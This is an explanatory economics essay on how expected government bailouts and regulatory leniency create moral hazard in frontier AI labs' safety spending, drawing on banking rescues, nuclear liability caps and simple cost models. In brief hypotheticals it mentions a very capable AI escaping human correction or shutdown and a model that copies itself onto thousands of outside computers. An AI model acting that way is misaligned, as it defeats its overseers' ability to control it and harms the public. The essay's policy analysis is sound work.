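# Expected Bailouts and Expected Regulatory Leniency as Sources of Moral Hazard in AI Development

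## Moral hazard, bailouts and lenient regulators

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear part of the loss. The term comes from insurance, but economists apply it more widely. Governments can create it too. A company that builds advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may expect the state to cover its losses if it fails, or not to intervene when its work becomes dangerous. Either expectation gives the company a reason to spend less on safety. Banks have had both expectations for decades, and most of the vocabulary for discussing the problem comes from banking.

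### Insurance and limited liability

Suppose a cyclist with a $1,000 bicycle is deciding whether to buy a $60 lock that would cut the chance of theft by ten percentage points over the life of the bicycle. Without insurance, the lock saves her $100 on average, so she buys it. With full insurance, that saving goes to the insurer, so the lock is no longer worth its price to her, even if she is honest and careful by temperament. If the policy has a $200 deductible, meaning she pays the first $200 of any loss, the lock saves her $20 on average. That is still less than its price, so the insurer may refuse to pay for any bicycle that its owner left unlocked. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists deductibles, premiums that follow the risk, monitoring, and conditions on coverage among the tools that insurers use against moral hazard.

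A company's legal form gives its shareholders something like the cyclist's insurance. Under limited liability, they can lose only the money they put into the company. Creditors and accident victims can claim the company's assets but not the shareholders' houses. This lets thousands of strangers finance a risky venture together. It also means that when a company causes more harm than it can pay for, the victims bear the remaining losses.

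Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what follows. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, exactly as if the harm had been $30,000, so the other $70,000 has no effect on how careful that person is. In Shavell's model, x is the cost of the care that a firm takes, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L is the harm if the accident happens. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

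x + p(x)L.

A firm whose assets, y, are smaller than L can lose only y. If it must pay whenever it causes harm, and cares only about its average outcome, it minimises x + p(x)y rather than x + p(x)L, and so takes less care. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets whose nuclear plant could cause losses in the billions. If an accident would cost $5 billion, a safety measure that lowers its probability by one percentage point saves society $50 million on average, but saves the utility only $1 million. The utility will therefore skip many worthwhile safety measures, and it may build a plant that should not be built.

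Shavell found the problem milder under a negligence rule, where a firm that took proper care owes nothing. Escaping liability altogether can be reason enough to take care, even for a firm with less money than the harm it might cause. Voluntary insurance does not reliably solve the problem. The person with $30,000 has good reason not to buy $100,000 of cover, because seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else.

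Moral hazard can arise without any government promise, but the prospect of a bailout or subsidy can add to it by capping what a firm stands to lose. Trout calls this charity hazard. An insurer charges for cover and can require precautions, but a government that steps in after a disaster has often done neither.

### Continental Illinois

A bailout is state support that protects a failing firm, or those with claims on it, from losses. The firm and its claimants fared very differently in the case that popularized the phrase "too big to fail."

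Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, more than doubled its assets between 1976 and 1981, to $45 billion, largely by lending to companies. It bought about $1 billion of oil and gas loans from Penn Square, a small Oklahoma bank that failed in July 1982 after lending recklessly. Continental had few ordinary savers, partly because Illinois law kept it from opening branches, so it borrowed from other banks and foreign money markets. According to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*, insured deposits made up only about 15 percent of its liabilities. Most of its lenders therefore had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. They did so in May 1984, and the bank lost about 30 percent of its funding in ten days.

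Regulators assembled $2 billion in emergency capital. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures American bank deposits, also promised to protect every depositor and general creditor, although the legal limit on insurance was $100,000. When withdrawals continued, the FDIC bought bad loans from the bank, injected $1 billion in new capital and took 80 percent ownership.

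The FDIC's own history of the episode, *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*, reports that depositors and creditors lost nothing. Even the parent company's bondholders escaped losses, because existing debt contracts required the FDIC to put its capital into the parent rather than directly into the bank. Shareholders lost almost everything, and the top managers and the board lost their jobs. The FDIC estimated its own loss at about $1.1 billion.

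At least 180 other banks had substantial sums at stake in Continental, and regulators feared that depositors would run from larger banks with similar bad loans. C. T. Conover, who supervised national banks as Comptroller of the Currency, admitted to Congress that regulators had no way to manage the failure of the very largest banks. Many took him to mean the eleven largest. Congressman Stewart McKinney replied that the country now had a new kind of bank, called "too big to fail."

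The phrase "too big to fail" is slightly misleading, since Continental's owners and managers did fail; the FDIC's historians would have preferred "too big to liquidate". The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's preliminary staff report, *Governmental Rescues of "Too-Big-to-Fail" Financial Institutions* (2010), defines the term more exactly. A firm is too big to fail if regulators judge that its failure would be disorderly unless they protect at least some creditors whom the ordinary safety net doesn't cover. They may reach that judgment because the firm is large, because it owes other firms so much that its default would make them fail too, or because it resembles other firms so closely that its collapse would frighten their lenders.

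### The rescues of 2008

In 2008, after heavy losses on American home loans, the government extended this treatment far beyond ordinary banks, though not to every troubled firm. It covered the investment bank Bear Stearns, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the insurer AIG, which had sold other firms protection against defaults.

| Firm | What the government did | Depositors and other creditors | Shareholders |
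|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns | Lent $29 billion so that JPMorgan would buy it | Kept their claims, with JPMorgan now behind them | Got $10 a share, against $32 shortly before |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Took control and bought $145 billion of stock by August 2010 | Lost nothing | Lost nearly everything |
| Lehman Brothers | Let it go bankrupt | Took losses | Lost everything |
| AIG | Lent $85 billion at first, and more later | Major trading partners received about $80 billion, all that AIG owed them | Gave up a 79.9 percent stake |
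| Washington Mutual | Closed it and sold most of it to JPMorgan | Depositors lost nothing; unsecured bondholders got no protection | Lost nearly everything |
| Citigroup | Bought $45 billion of preferred stock and shared the risk on $310 billion of assets | Lost nothing | Remained owners, beside a state that came to hold 34 percent |

Managers fared unevenly. The government replaced the chief executives of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and AIG, while Citigroup's stayed until 2012.

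Estimates of what the public paid depend on what is counted. CBO (2024), the budget office of the US Congress, put the net cost of the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the best-known of the rescue funds, at $31 billion out of $444 billion disbursed. The program's support for financial institutions made a net gain of $9 billion, even after a $15 billion loss on AIG. Lucas (2019), in *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts*, estimated the cost of the American bailouts as a whole at about $500 billion and found that the largest direct beneficiaries were the unsecured creditors of financial firms. The two figures are compatible because the larger one also covers Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, the central bank's emergency lending and expanded deposit insurance, according to a later brief from MIT Sloan. That estimate also counts the value of the risk taxpayers bore, whether or not the money was repaid. This makes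 it the better measure for moral hazard, because a guarantee can change behaviour even if nobody ever draws on it.

### Promises that are hard to keep

A government can easily promise not to rescue large firms, and it would like them and their lenders to believe it. Lenders would then watch the firms' risks, and owners would limit them. But once a firm is in trouble, it has already taken the risks. Refusing to help cannot undo them and may set off a panic, so a rescue looks like the better choice. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the government has reason to break its promise when the time comes to keep it. Lenders can foresee this, so they give the promise less weight from the start. The rescue does its harm later, by encouraging the next firm to take more risks.

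Shortly before Continental's collapse, the FDIC had begun a trial policy of making large depositors at failed banks share in the losses. It hoped to extend the policy to banks of every size, but abandoned it when Continental became the first very large bank to get into trouble. Congress tried again in 1991 with a law that required the FDIC to handle failed banks at the least cost to itself, except when a failure threatened the whole financial system. Some economists thought the new restrictions would make rescues rarer, while others thought the law only formalized the existing practice of rescuing large banks.

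The test came in September 2008, when the government let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt on a Monday. Lehman's default pushed a large money market fund, where investors kept cash they considered as safe as a bank deposit, below its intended value of a dollar a share, and investors began pulling money out of similar funds. On Tuesday the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion. The sequence repeated ten days later, when Washington Mutual's bondholders took losses. Corporate customers withdrew billions from Wachovia, another big bank, the next day, and regulators used the 1991 exception for the first time.

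Rescue is still not certain. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, explained in the same month that Lehman's troubles had been public for so long that investors had had time to prepare. Some of those investors had watched the government help Bear Stearns in March and may well have expected the same for Lehman. Firms and their lenders can only estimate how likely a rescue is, and that estimate changes with each case.

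Regulators' promises to be strict face the same problem. In banking, regulatory forbearance means that an authority chooses not to use a power to restrain, penalise or close a bank when its own standards call for it. For example, a supervisor may let a bank stay open with less capital than the rules require, in the hope that it will recover. This practice became notorious in the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s.

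Regulators also showed Continental some leniency. After Penn Square failed in 1982, Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, urged Continental's directors to change both their managers and their lending policy. According to one account that the FDIC historians repeat, the directors refused and warned that such a step would destroy the bank and that the regulators would be blamed. Because the bank was fragile, the regulators did not insist. In 1983 they obtained a formal agreement on lending and funding that left the top management and the dividend in place. Conover maintained that nothing more would have helped, and the historians think it likely that the damage was already done. If so, the leniency that mattered came earlier, while Continental was growing fast. Regulators held back then because the bank was profitable. Charles Partee, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said of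 such periods that being tough with banks was "just not going to be acceptable".

### Frontier labs

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model can write software, discuss a medical diagnosis and carry out long tasks on a computer. The worst fears about these models also come from that breadth. A model that helps a biologist design a vaccine might help someone else make a pathogen. One that finds flaws in software for its owners to repair might find the same flaws for an attacker who wants to shut down a power grid. Many researchers also fear that a very capable system could pursue aims its developers never intended, and that people could lose the ability to correct it or switch it off.

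Such an accident would mostly hurt people who are not the lab's customers and so cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has an interest in the matter, argues that market pressure is weakest against catastrophes of this sort and that insurers could do the most good there. A pandemic can cause trillions of dollars in damage, so even a very rich lab may be judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages it owes) for the accidents that matter most.

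Governments call frontier AI labs strategically important. Armed forces and intelligence agencies want to use their models, finance ministries hope for faster growth, and American and Chinese officials each worry that the other country will get ahead. Few companies have the chips, researchers and money to build these models, so a government cannot easily replace a lab that it loses or stops. Continental Illinois's size made regulators hesitate to discipline the bank, and they later rescued its creditors because so many other banks depended on it. A government that depends on a frontier lab will have similar reasons to rescue it from failure and to let it keep operating when its models are dangerous.

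## Telling protection from failure apart from protection from restraint

A lab has protection from failure if it expects the state to absorb its losses. It has protection from restraint if it expects the state not to stop or delay its dangerous work. The two are easy to confuse because both look like favours from a friendly government, and the same lab may receive both. They differ in what triggers them, who benefits, and whether they apply before or after the harm.

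### Trigger, beneficiary and timing

A government considers a bailout when losses have left a firm unable to pay what it owes, or soon will. The bailout benefits whoever would otherwise have borne the loss, and they may be the lenders rather than the owners, as at Continental Illinois. Expecting another rescue on those terms makes lenders less watchful, but shareholders gain little from it beyond cheaper loans.

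Forbearance begins with a danger, such as a new model that tests show could help an amateur make a pathogen. Suppose the authority's own rules require it to block the release, but it lets the release go ahead. The lab receives no bailout, but its owners collect revenue from a product they would otherwise have had to hold back. The people who bear the risk may never learn that an official could have removed it.

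Both protections can change a lab's behaviour long before the state acts. A lab that expects a rescue in five years can cut its safety budget today. But by the time a government decides on a bailout, it can usually only choose who pays for a loss that has already occurred. A government deciding whether to restrain a lab can still prevent the harm, or at least cut it short.

A regulator that waives a fine after an accident is exercising forbearance, because it has chosen not to use a power to penalise. But the accident has already happened and the waiver only lowers its cost to the lab, so the effect on the lab's incentives is closer to that of a small bailout.

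### Failure by market and failure by accident

A lab can go bankrupt because a rival sells an equally good model for a tenth of the price, or because criminals used its model to shut down a power grid and the courts awarded more in damages than the lab owns. The state might rescue the lab in either case, but only the expectation of rescue in the second case directly lowers the penalty for carelessness.

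Suppose the shareholders' stake in a lab is worth $40 billion, and a $300 million safety measure would cut the probability of a ruinous accident by one percentage point. The measure saves the shareholders $400 million on average, which is more than it costs. If they think there is an even chance that the state would make them whole after such an accident, the saving falls to $200 million, which is less than the measure costs. A promise to rescue the lab only from a price war leaves the saving at about $400 million, because the shareholders would still lose their whole stake in an accident.

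A rescue from commercial failure can affect safety indirectly, and not always for the worse. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners who go bankrupt lose both their current assets and their future profits. If accidents are the main threat to the firm's survival, it may take even more care than a firm rich enough to pay for all the harm it might do. If poor profits are the main threat, spending on safety makes bankruptcy more likely, and the firm takes less care than its limited assets alone would predict. The model assumes that profits cluster around one likely value. Evans and Gilpatric acknowledge that this may not suit a firm launching a major new product that could either succeed or fail, a description that fits some AI labs.

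There is some evidence that financial distress makes firms less careful. *Down the Tubes* (Ohlrogge, 2023) followed roughly 350 American firms that discharged pollutants into public waterways and later declared bankruptcy. As bankruptcy approached, they exceeded their permitted limits 50 percent more often. After they filed, the rate returned to its earlier level. If labs behave similarly, a government that relieved a lab of commercial pressure might remove a reason to skimp on safety. But water pollution is a routine harm that inspectors can measure, and a lab might respond differently when the danger is a rare catastrophe.

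A government that wants to rescue firms only from bad luck has to work out why they are failing. *Other Resolution Alternatives*, a chapter on how American authorities dealt with failing banks, describes how the FDIC tried this in the 1980s, when falling farm incomes and land prices ruined many rural banks. Its Capital Forbearance Program temporarily excused banks from capital requirements if at least a quarter of their loans were in farming or energy. A bank also had to show that its weakness came from the economy, not from mismanagement or excessive expenses or dividends. This program and a smaller one that let banks spread farm losses over seven years covered 334 banks, about a fifth of which later failed.

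The same test would be harder to apply to a lab. An accident may frighten away customers, and the lab may run out of money a year later without losing a lawsuit. Its managers could then blame a weak market. If they expect the government to accept that explanation, a promise to cover only commercial failures also partly protects them from the cost of accidents.

There are also arguments for deliberately rescuing a lab that has caused a disaster. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when one lab causes more damage than it can pay for, the other labs should cover the rest. The simplest version would make the responsible lab spend everything it has before the others pay, which would preserve most of its reason to be careful. But Friedman would consider exceptions if the lab were close to a major safety breakthrough, or if its collapse might hand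 its staff and technology to a less scrupulous company or a foreign competitor. The industry would fund the rescue in Friedman's scheme, but a government could use the same argument to justify a bailout. Friedman suggests making the help a loan, which would restore some of the penalty if the lab survived to repay it.

### Four kinds of firm

Because the protections are separate, a firm can have either one, both or neither.

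| | The state would restrain it | The state would not restrain it |
|---|---|---|
| The state would not rescue it | A restaurant. Inspectors can close its kitchen, and nobody will pay its debts if it poisons its customers. | A polluting factory in a town that needs the jobs. Inspectors overlook its discharges, but it will go bankrupt if sales fall or its neighbours win in court. |
| The state would rescue it | The owner of an American nuclear plant. The law caps what it owes for an accident, but a regulator can shut the plant. | An insolvent savings and loan association in the 1980s. Regulators let it stay open, and the government guaranteed its deposits. |

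A frontier lab could belong in any of these cells. The government might rescue it because the armed forces rely on its models, yet insist on approving each release. Or officials might let it release whatever it likes because they want to stay ahead of China, yet feel no duty to its investors if it ran out of money.

In practice, the boundaries are less sharp. A lab might put the chance of a rescue at 30 percent and of official tolerance at 80 percent. It might expect tolerance for a model that finds flaws in software but not for one that can design a biological virus. Its lenders might expect a rescue even if its shareholders do not.

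### Insolvent banks that stayed open

A bank that owes more than it owns can stay open only if its supervisor does not close it and its depositors do not withdraw their money. Forbearance meets the first condition, and deposit insurance keeps most depositors from leaving. A bank that stays open this way therefore has both protections. Without the insurance, withdrawals would soon force it to close, however lenient the supervisor was.

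One American program combined the two protections in a single transaction. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, savings banks had to pay depositors more than they earned on their old mortgages. From 1982 the FDIC let some of them issue "net worth certificates". In an example from *Other Resolution Alternatives*, a bank with assets of 1,000 and liabilities of 1,050 gave the FDIC a certificate for 100 and received a promissory note for the same amount, with no cash changing hands. The regulator counted the note as an asset and the certificate as capital, so the bank's capital, as the regulator measured it, rose from -50 to 50. Ordinary accounting rules did not recognise the certificate as capital.

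The note protected the bank from failure by putting the government's credit behind it. Accepting the certificate as capital protected the bank from restraint by excusing it from the usual consequences of insolvency. The FDIC tried to limit the damage by admitting only banks whose losses were not due to mismanagement, and by watching them closely. Of the 29 banks that took part, 22 needed no further help, and the other seven cost the FDIC about $480 million.

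The government insurer for savings and loan associations had less choice. It had the legal power to close failing associations but not the cash to do so, because closing one meant paying its insured depositors. So it used forbearance extensively and eventually became insolvent itself.

### The nuclear liability cap

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gives nuclear power an unusually explicit form of protection from failure. Congress wanted private companies to build reactors, but the prospect of enormous claims after an accident deterred them. Under the original scheme, operators carried $60 million of private insurance, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The act capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million.

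Industry money has since replaced most of the federal money. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current system for large reactors. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $166 million per reactor. Together these sources provide about $16.3 billion, which is also the industry's liability limit. Congress would decide whether to compensate victims beyond that, and the law does not specify where the money would come from.

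The worst accidents could exceed the cap. A draft of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2021 report to Congress collected estimates for five plants whose owners had applied to renew their licences. The most expensive accident, at the Fermi 2 reactor in Michigan, would do $56.8 billion of damage outside the plant, with an estimated probability of about seven in a million per year. If it happened today, roughly $40 billion of the damage would fall on victims or taxpayers.

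The draft acknowledges that this creates some moral hazard. Once an accident is large enough to reach the cap, a larger one doesn't increase the operator's liability, so the operator has little financial reason to make a special effort to prevent the largest releases. Sharing the excess weakens the penalty further, because a company whose reactor melts down pays the same contribution per reactor as a careful company.

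Operators still have a lot to lose. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million, and Price-Anderson does not cover damage to an operator's own plant. Since then, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required owners to insure against clean-up costs. Its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the minimum at $1.06 billion per site.

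None of this protects an operator from restraint. The commission can revoke a licence, and Trout considers that threat important when pressure from the rest of the industry fails. After Three Mile Island, nuclear companies realised that one operator's accident could turn the public against them all, so they set up an institute to inspect plants and spread good practice. Its inspections now affect the premiums operators pay to the industry's own mutual insurer.

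Supporters of the cap value the assured source of compensation, while critics call it a subsidy, and both views are reasonable. Operators must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release, so victims can more easily collect what the law provides, but operators do not pay the full expected cost of the worst accidents.

### Charity hazard

The term "charity hazard" comes from research on natural disasters. After floods in 2002, European governments gave their citizens billions of euros in aid. Raschky and Weck-Hannemann (2007), in *Charity Hazard*, asked why so much of the damage was uninsured. One explanation is that people turn down insurance because they expect help from the government and private donors.

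Trout applies the idea to firms that might cause a disaster. Unlike a household that relies on flood aid, a careless lab can make the disaster itself more likely. In Trout's account, the government is the insurer of last resort because it cannot credibly promise to refuse help after a major disaster, just as it could not with large banks.

Trout argues that charity hazard can arise in frontier AI only if an accident is serious enough to trigger an emergency response and the government considers the industry too important to let collapse. Trout thinks the worst accidents that experts warn of would certainly meet the first condition, and that the second is becoming more likely as American administrations of both parties come to treat AI as critical to security and growth.

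Trout lists three forms of help other than cash for an insolvent lab: emergency work to contain the accident, relief for victims, and favourable loans or contracts that help the industry recover. Suppose a lab loses control of a model that copies itself onto thousands of outside computers, and government teams spend $2 billion removing it. If the lab does not repay the government, taxpayers have paid part of the cost of its accident, even though the lab was never close to bankruptcy.

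Relief for victims protects the lab only if it reduces what the lab has to pay. Suppose a lab with $50 billion in assets causes $40 billion of damage, and the government pays victims $15 billion without asking for it back. If the victims can claim only the remainder, the lab owes $25 billion. But if the damage comes to $1 trillion, the lab stands to lose its entire $50 billion even with the relief, unless the relief comes with a law that limits victims' claims.

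Trout looked briefly at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found that such charity seemed quite limited, but the companies responsible still relied on the government's emergency services and funds. Repaying the government removes most of the subsidy, but a company that can count on public responders has less reason to pay for its own. Trout adds that charity is less likely where an accident would provoke a regulatory backlash.

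One remedy is for the government to acknowledge that it is the insurer and charge for the coverage. The United States has more or less done this for floods, terrorism and nuclear accidents, but it has struggled to match the price to the risk. Nuclear plants, for example, paid for federal indemnity according to their power. At the highest rate set in 1977, $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of heat output, the owner of a reactor producing three million kilowatts would have paid $90,000 a year, however well they ran it. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, pointed out that such a fee could not reward any precaution except building a less powerful reactor. The paper proposed charging AI developers for each training run, based on experts' estimates of the risk.

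An explicit guarantee, even a badly priced one, may be better than an implicit one. Trout reports evidence that the terrorism program made insurers less careful than similar programs abroad did. But the terrorism and nuclear programs also led private companies to buy more insurance, because they knew where their own responsibility ended. An implicit guarantee gives a lab the same reason to be less careful without requiring it to insure any part of the risk.

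### Contracts, nationalisation and missing powers

When the government pays a fair price for a service it needs, the contract is an ordinary purchase, even if it keeps a lab in business. The contract is a bailout if the government overpays because the lab would otherwise fail.

A contract can also include protection from the cost of accidents. Companies that run nuclear facilities for the US Department of Energy have a liability limit of $16.6 billion per accident, and the department can cover all of it. That removes far more of the penalty than the arrangement for commercial reactors. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the department can still fine contractors for safety violations, and their directors and employees can face criminal charges for deliberately breaking the rules. The Department of Energy (2023) maintains that the indemnity supports safe practice. That is plausible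 if the department uses its other powers, since the indemnity alone gives a contractor no reason to be careful.

Nationalisation can save a lab's models even as its shareholders lose everything. Customers keep their service, and lenders may get their money back. Shareholders who expect this outcome have no protection from failure, so the prospect of nationalisation gives them no financial reason to take more risk. But founders who care more about completing the technology than about their shares may find it reassuring that the state would continue their work.

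In the United States, Congress can bar the states from regulating an industry. Such a law protects a lab from restraint by the states, although state officials who have lost the power to act are not showing forbearance. This protection is more secure than a lenient official's, because the next official may be stricter, while repealing the law takes another act of Congress. The lab gains little freedom, however, if a federal agency enforces equally strict rules in place of the state ones.

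A regulator may also have no power over AI models. This is an absence of regulation rather than forbearance, because nobody has decided to leave a power unused. The lab is equally free to make a dangerous release in both situations, but a lenient regulator could block the next one as soon as its leadership changed its mind. If no regulator has the power, the legislature would first have to create it. A lab that expects the legislature to do nothing has protection from restraint even though no official has shown it leniency.

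## How each expectation changes what a lab will spend on safety

A lab that builds a dangerous AI model can lose money in two ways. A regulator may stop the release, or the model may reach the public and cause a disaster that ruins the company. Regulatory leniency makes the first loss less likely, and a bailout makes the second smaller. A simple mathematical model can compare these effects. It is an illustration, not a result from the economic literature, and its numbers are round figures rather than estimates.

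### One safety step

Suppose the lab can pay for an extra safety step, such as another month of testing and retraining, before it releases a new model.

- x is the amount by which the step lowers the chance that the model is dangerous.
- d is the chance that a regulator would catch a dangerous model.
- D is what the lab loses if the regulator then stops the release.
- f is the chance that the regulator catches the model but spares the lab anyway.
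- a is the chance that a dangerous model causes a catastrophe once it is out.
- W is the lab's whole worth, which its owners lose in a catastrophe.
- b is the share of W that a rescue would give back to them.

If the lab cares only about its average outcome, it will pay up to

x[d(1 − f)D + (1 − d(1 − f))a(1 − b)W].

The regulator catches and stops a dangerous model with probability d(1 − f), so the lab loses d(1 − f)D to halts on average. The regulator misses the model or lets it through with probability 1 − d(1 − f). Multiplying that probability by a gives the chance of a catastrophe, and (1 − b)W is what the owners lose after any rescue. The sum in square brackets is therefore the average cost to the lab of having built a dangerous model, and the step avoids that cost with probability x. Because the lab is judgment-proof, its loss stops at W, however great the harm.

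Suppose the safety step lowers the chance that a model is dangerous by ten percentage points. Also assume that the regulator catches 80 percent of dangerous models, that a halt costs the lab $50 billion, that a dangerous model has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it is released, and that the lab is worth $1 trillion.

| What the lab expects | Value of avoiding a halt | Value of avoiding ruin | Most it will pay for the step |
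|---|---|---|---|
| Neither protection | $4.0 billion | $0.4 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Certain rescue | $4.0 billion | Nothing | $4.0 billion |
| Certain leniency | Nothing | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Both | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

In the top row, the risk of ruin gives the lab little reason to be careful because the regulator stops four out of five dangerous models before release. A bailout therefore removes only a small part of the lab's reason to be careful. Leniency removes the larger part, but the lab would still spend $2.0 billion on safety because leniency also lets out five times as many dangerous models, which gives the lab more to fear from an accident.

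A lab that expected a 30 percent chance of a full bailout and an 80 percent chance of regulatory leniency would also pay about $2.0 billion.

All of these figures are far below what the step is worth to everyone else. If a catastrophe would do $50 trillion of harm, and a halt still counts as a loss of $50 billion, the step is worth $24 billion. A lab with neither protection would pay at most $4.4 billion for it. Removing both protections would therefore still leave most of the gap, $19.6 billion, because the lab cannot lose more than it has.

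However, the comparison with $24 billion assumes a strict regulator. If the regulator is certain to be lenient, the lab's precautions are the public's only protection from a dangerous model, and the same step is worth $100 billion. Leniency therefore makes the lab's precautions more valuable to society while making the lab less willing to pay for them.

### Letting a model through and discouraging care

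Suppose the safety step costs $3 billion and cuts the chance of a dangerous model from 15 percent to 5 percent. A lab that expects neither a bailout nor regulatory leniency pays for it. The chance of a catastrophe is then 0.02 percent, which is the 5 percent chance that the model is dangerous, times the 20 percent chance that the regulator misses the danger, times the 2 percent chance that a dangerous model the regulator misses causes a catastrophe.

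If the regulator becomes lenient and the lab still takes the step, the chance of harm rises from 0.02 percent to 0.1 percent, because nobody stops the dangerous models. But a lab that expects leniency will pay at most $2.0 billion for the step, so it skips it, and the chance rises to 0.3 percent. With harm of $50 trillion, the average loss rises from $10 billion to $50 billion through leniency alone, and to $150 billion when the lab also skips the step.

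Only the last increase is moral hazard. The earlier one results from the regulator's inaction, not from any change in the lab's behaviour, so it would happen however conscientious the lab's managers were. Someone who judged a lenient policy by whether labs had cut their safety budgets would miss this earlier increase.

The two effects can also occur separately, because the lab bases its spending on the regulator's reputation, while the regulator's actual decision affects what reaches the public. If the lab skips the step because it expects leniency, but the regulator turns out to be strict, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.06 percent. If the lab takes the step because it expects strictness, but the regulator turns out to be lenient, the chance is 0.1 percent.

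A bailout comes after the catastrophe, so it can raise the danger only by changing what the lab does beforehand. A lab that is sure of rescue would still take the $3 billion step, because it would pay up to $4.0 billion for it. If the step cost $4.2 billion, the expected bailout would lead the lab to skip it, tripling the chance of a catastrophe from 0.02 to 0.06 percent.

### When a rescue weakens care more

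With certain rescue, the formula shrinks to x times dD. With certain leniency, it shrinks to x times aW. Starting from no protection, leniency therefore weakens care more than rescue does only if

dD > aW.

The left side is the average amount that a lab with a dangerous model would lose to a strict regulator, which is $40 billion in the example. The right side is the average amount it would lose to accidents if nobody stopped it from releasing the model, which is $20 billion. The right side would be larger if the regulator caught fewer than 40 percent of dangerous models, or if a released dangerous model had more than a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

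Suppose the regulator catches only 10 percent, perhaps because it has few people who can test a model, and the chance of a catastrophe after release is 20 percent. A lab that expects neither rescue nor leniency would now pay up to $18.5 billion for the step, nearly all of it to avoid ruin. It would pay at most $0.5 billion if it were certain of rescue, and up to $20 billion if it were instead certain of leniency.

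A lenient regulator can make a lab slightly more careful. A halt costs this lab $50 billion, but releasing a dangerous model would cost it $200 billion on average, so the lab is better off whenever a strict regulator catches a dangerous model before release. If the lab can no longer count on that, it has slightly more reason to check for itself. The same happens whenever aW is larger than D.

Leniency reduces the danger only if the safety step costs between $18.5 billion and $20 billion. In that range, it leads the lab to take a step it would otherwise skip, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 2.7 to 1.0 percent. If the step costs less than $18.5 billion, the lab takes it either way, and leniency raises the chance of a catastrophe from 0.9 to 1.0 percent.

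The model treats W as fixed, although a firm that expects a rescue may also expect more future profits and so have more to lose. It also leaves out rival labs, founders who misjudge the danger, and the founders' own wish to stay alive. Economists have published models of all of these.

### Liability, testing and approval

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer with a new algorithm and two periods in which to sell it. The developer can sell to everyone at once, or it can sell to a limited number of users, see what goes wrong, and then release the algorithm fully or withdraw it. Users pay for the benefit they get, but the algorithm also harms people who never bought it, and the harm grows with the number of users. Because the developer counts only the part of that harm that falls on itself, it chooses a larger test and withdraws the product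 less readily than would be best for society as a whole.

The standard economic remedy is to charge the developer for harm after it happens. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this leads to the right decisions if the developer can pay and agrees with the government about the risks. Limited liability undermines the remedy by capping what the developer pays. Suppose a developer sells a product for $20, its full value to each user, and each sale has a 1 percent chance of doing $10,000 of harm to others. The average harm is $100 per sale, so the product should not be sold. But if the charge cannot exceed the developer's revenue, as the paper assumes in its appendix, the developer expects to pay only 20 cents per sale, so it releases the product and may not test it first.

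A tax on expected harm, due before the release, does better because it stops harmful products in the second period, though the developer still tests on too many people in the first. A rule that requires a limited test, and then lets the regulator approve or forbid the full release, achieves the best outcome even under limited liability. This rule does not depend on the developer's ability to pay, because the regulator can forbid the release without collecting any money.

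This means leniency does more damage than it would if labs could pay for the harm they do. Requiring approval still works when a lab is judgment-proof, but a lenient regulator doesn't use it. The paper doesn't examine leniency. Its regulator does what is best for society in each period, and blocking a harmful release is still the best choice when the time comes, so f is zero in the terms of the simple model. Forbearance would require adding an official with other worries, such as losing a technological race or being blamed for a lab's collapse.

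The first version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) found that neither requiring approval nor requiring tests was enough, but that tests combined with liability came close to the best outcome when testing was cheap, even for developers with limited liability. If the best policy relies partly on liability, an expected bailout undermines it, whereas if testing and approval are enough, as in the 2026 version, only forbearance can undermine it.

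Chen and Hua, in *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (2026), also find that liability works less well for the largest harms. In their model, a well-designed liability rule can make firms do the right amount of research on AI's general risk, but no liability rule is fully efficient for research aimed at extreme risks. Regulation that limits those risks can perform better.

### Weak rules that backfire

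In the reversed example, the lab relaxed a little because the regulator might catch its mistakes. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) found a stronger version of this when two companies work on the same product. One develops a general-purpose model, and the other adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Both can spend on safety, safer products earn more, and the companies share the revenue.

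In their numerical example, the finished product has a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If the companies split the revenue equally, each contributes half of that. If a law then requires only the second company to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, which the product already exceeds, the developer can spend nothing on safety, knowing that its partner must make up the difference or earn nothing. Safety falls to 0.49. The developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25, while its partner's drops almost to zero. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of their model, some weak rule will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

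The regulator in this model punishes every breach, but the law requires little, so the model describes a weak law rather than forbearance. A strict law could have the same effect if companies expected the regulator to enforce only a small part of it.

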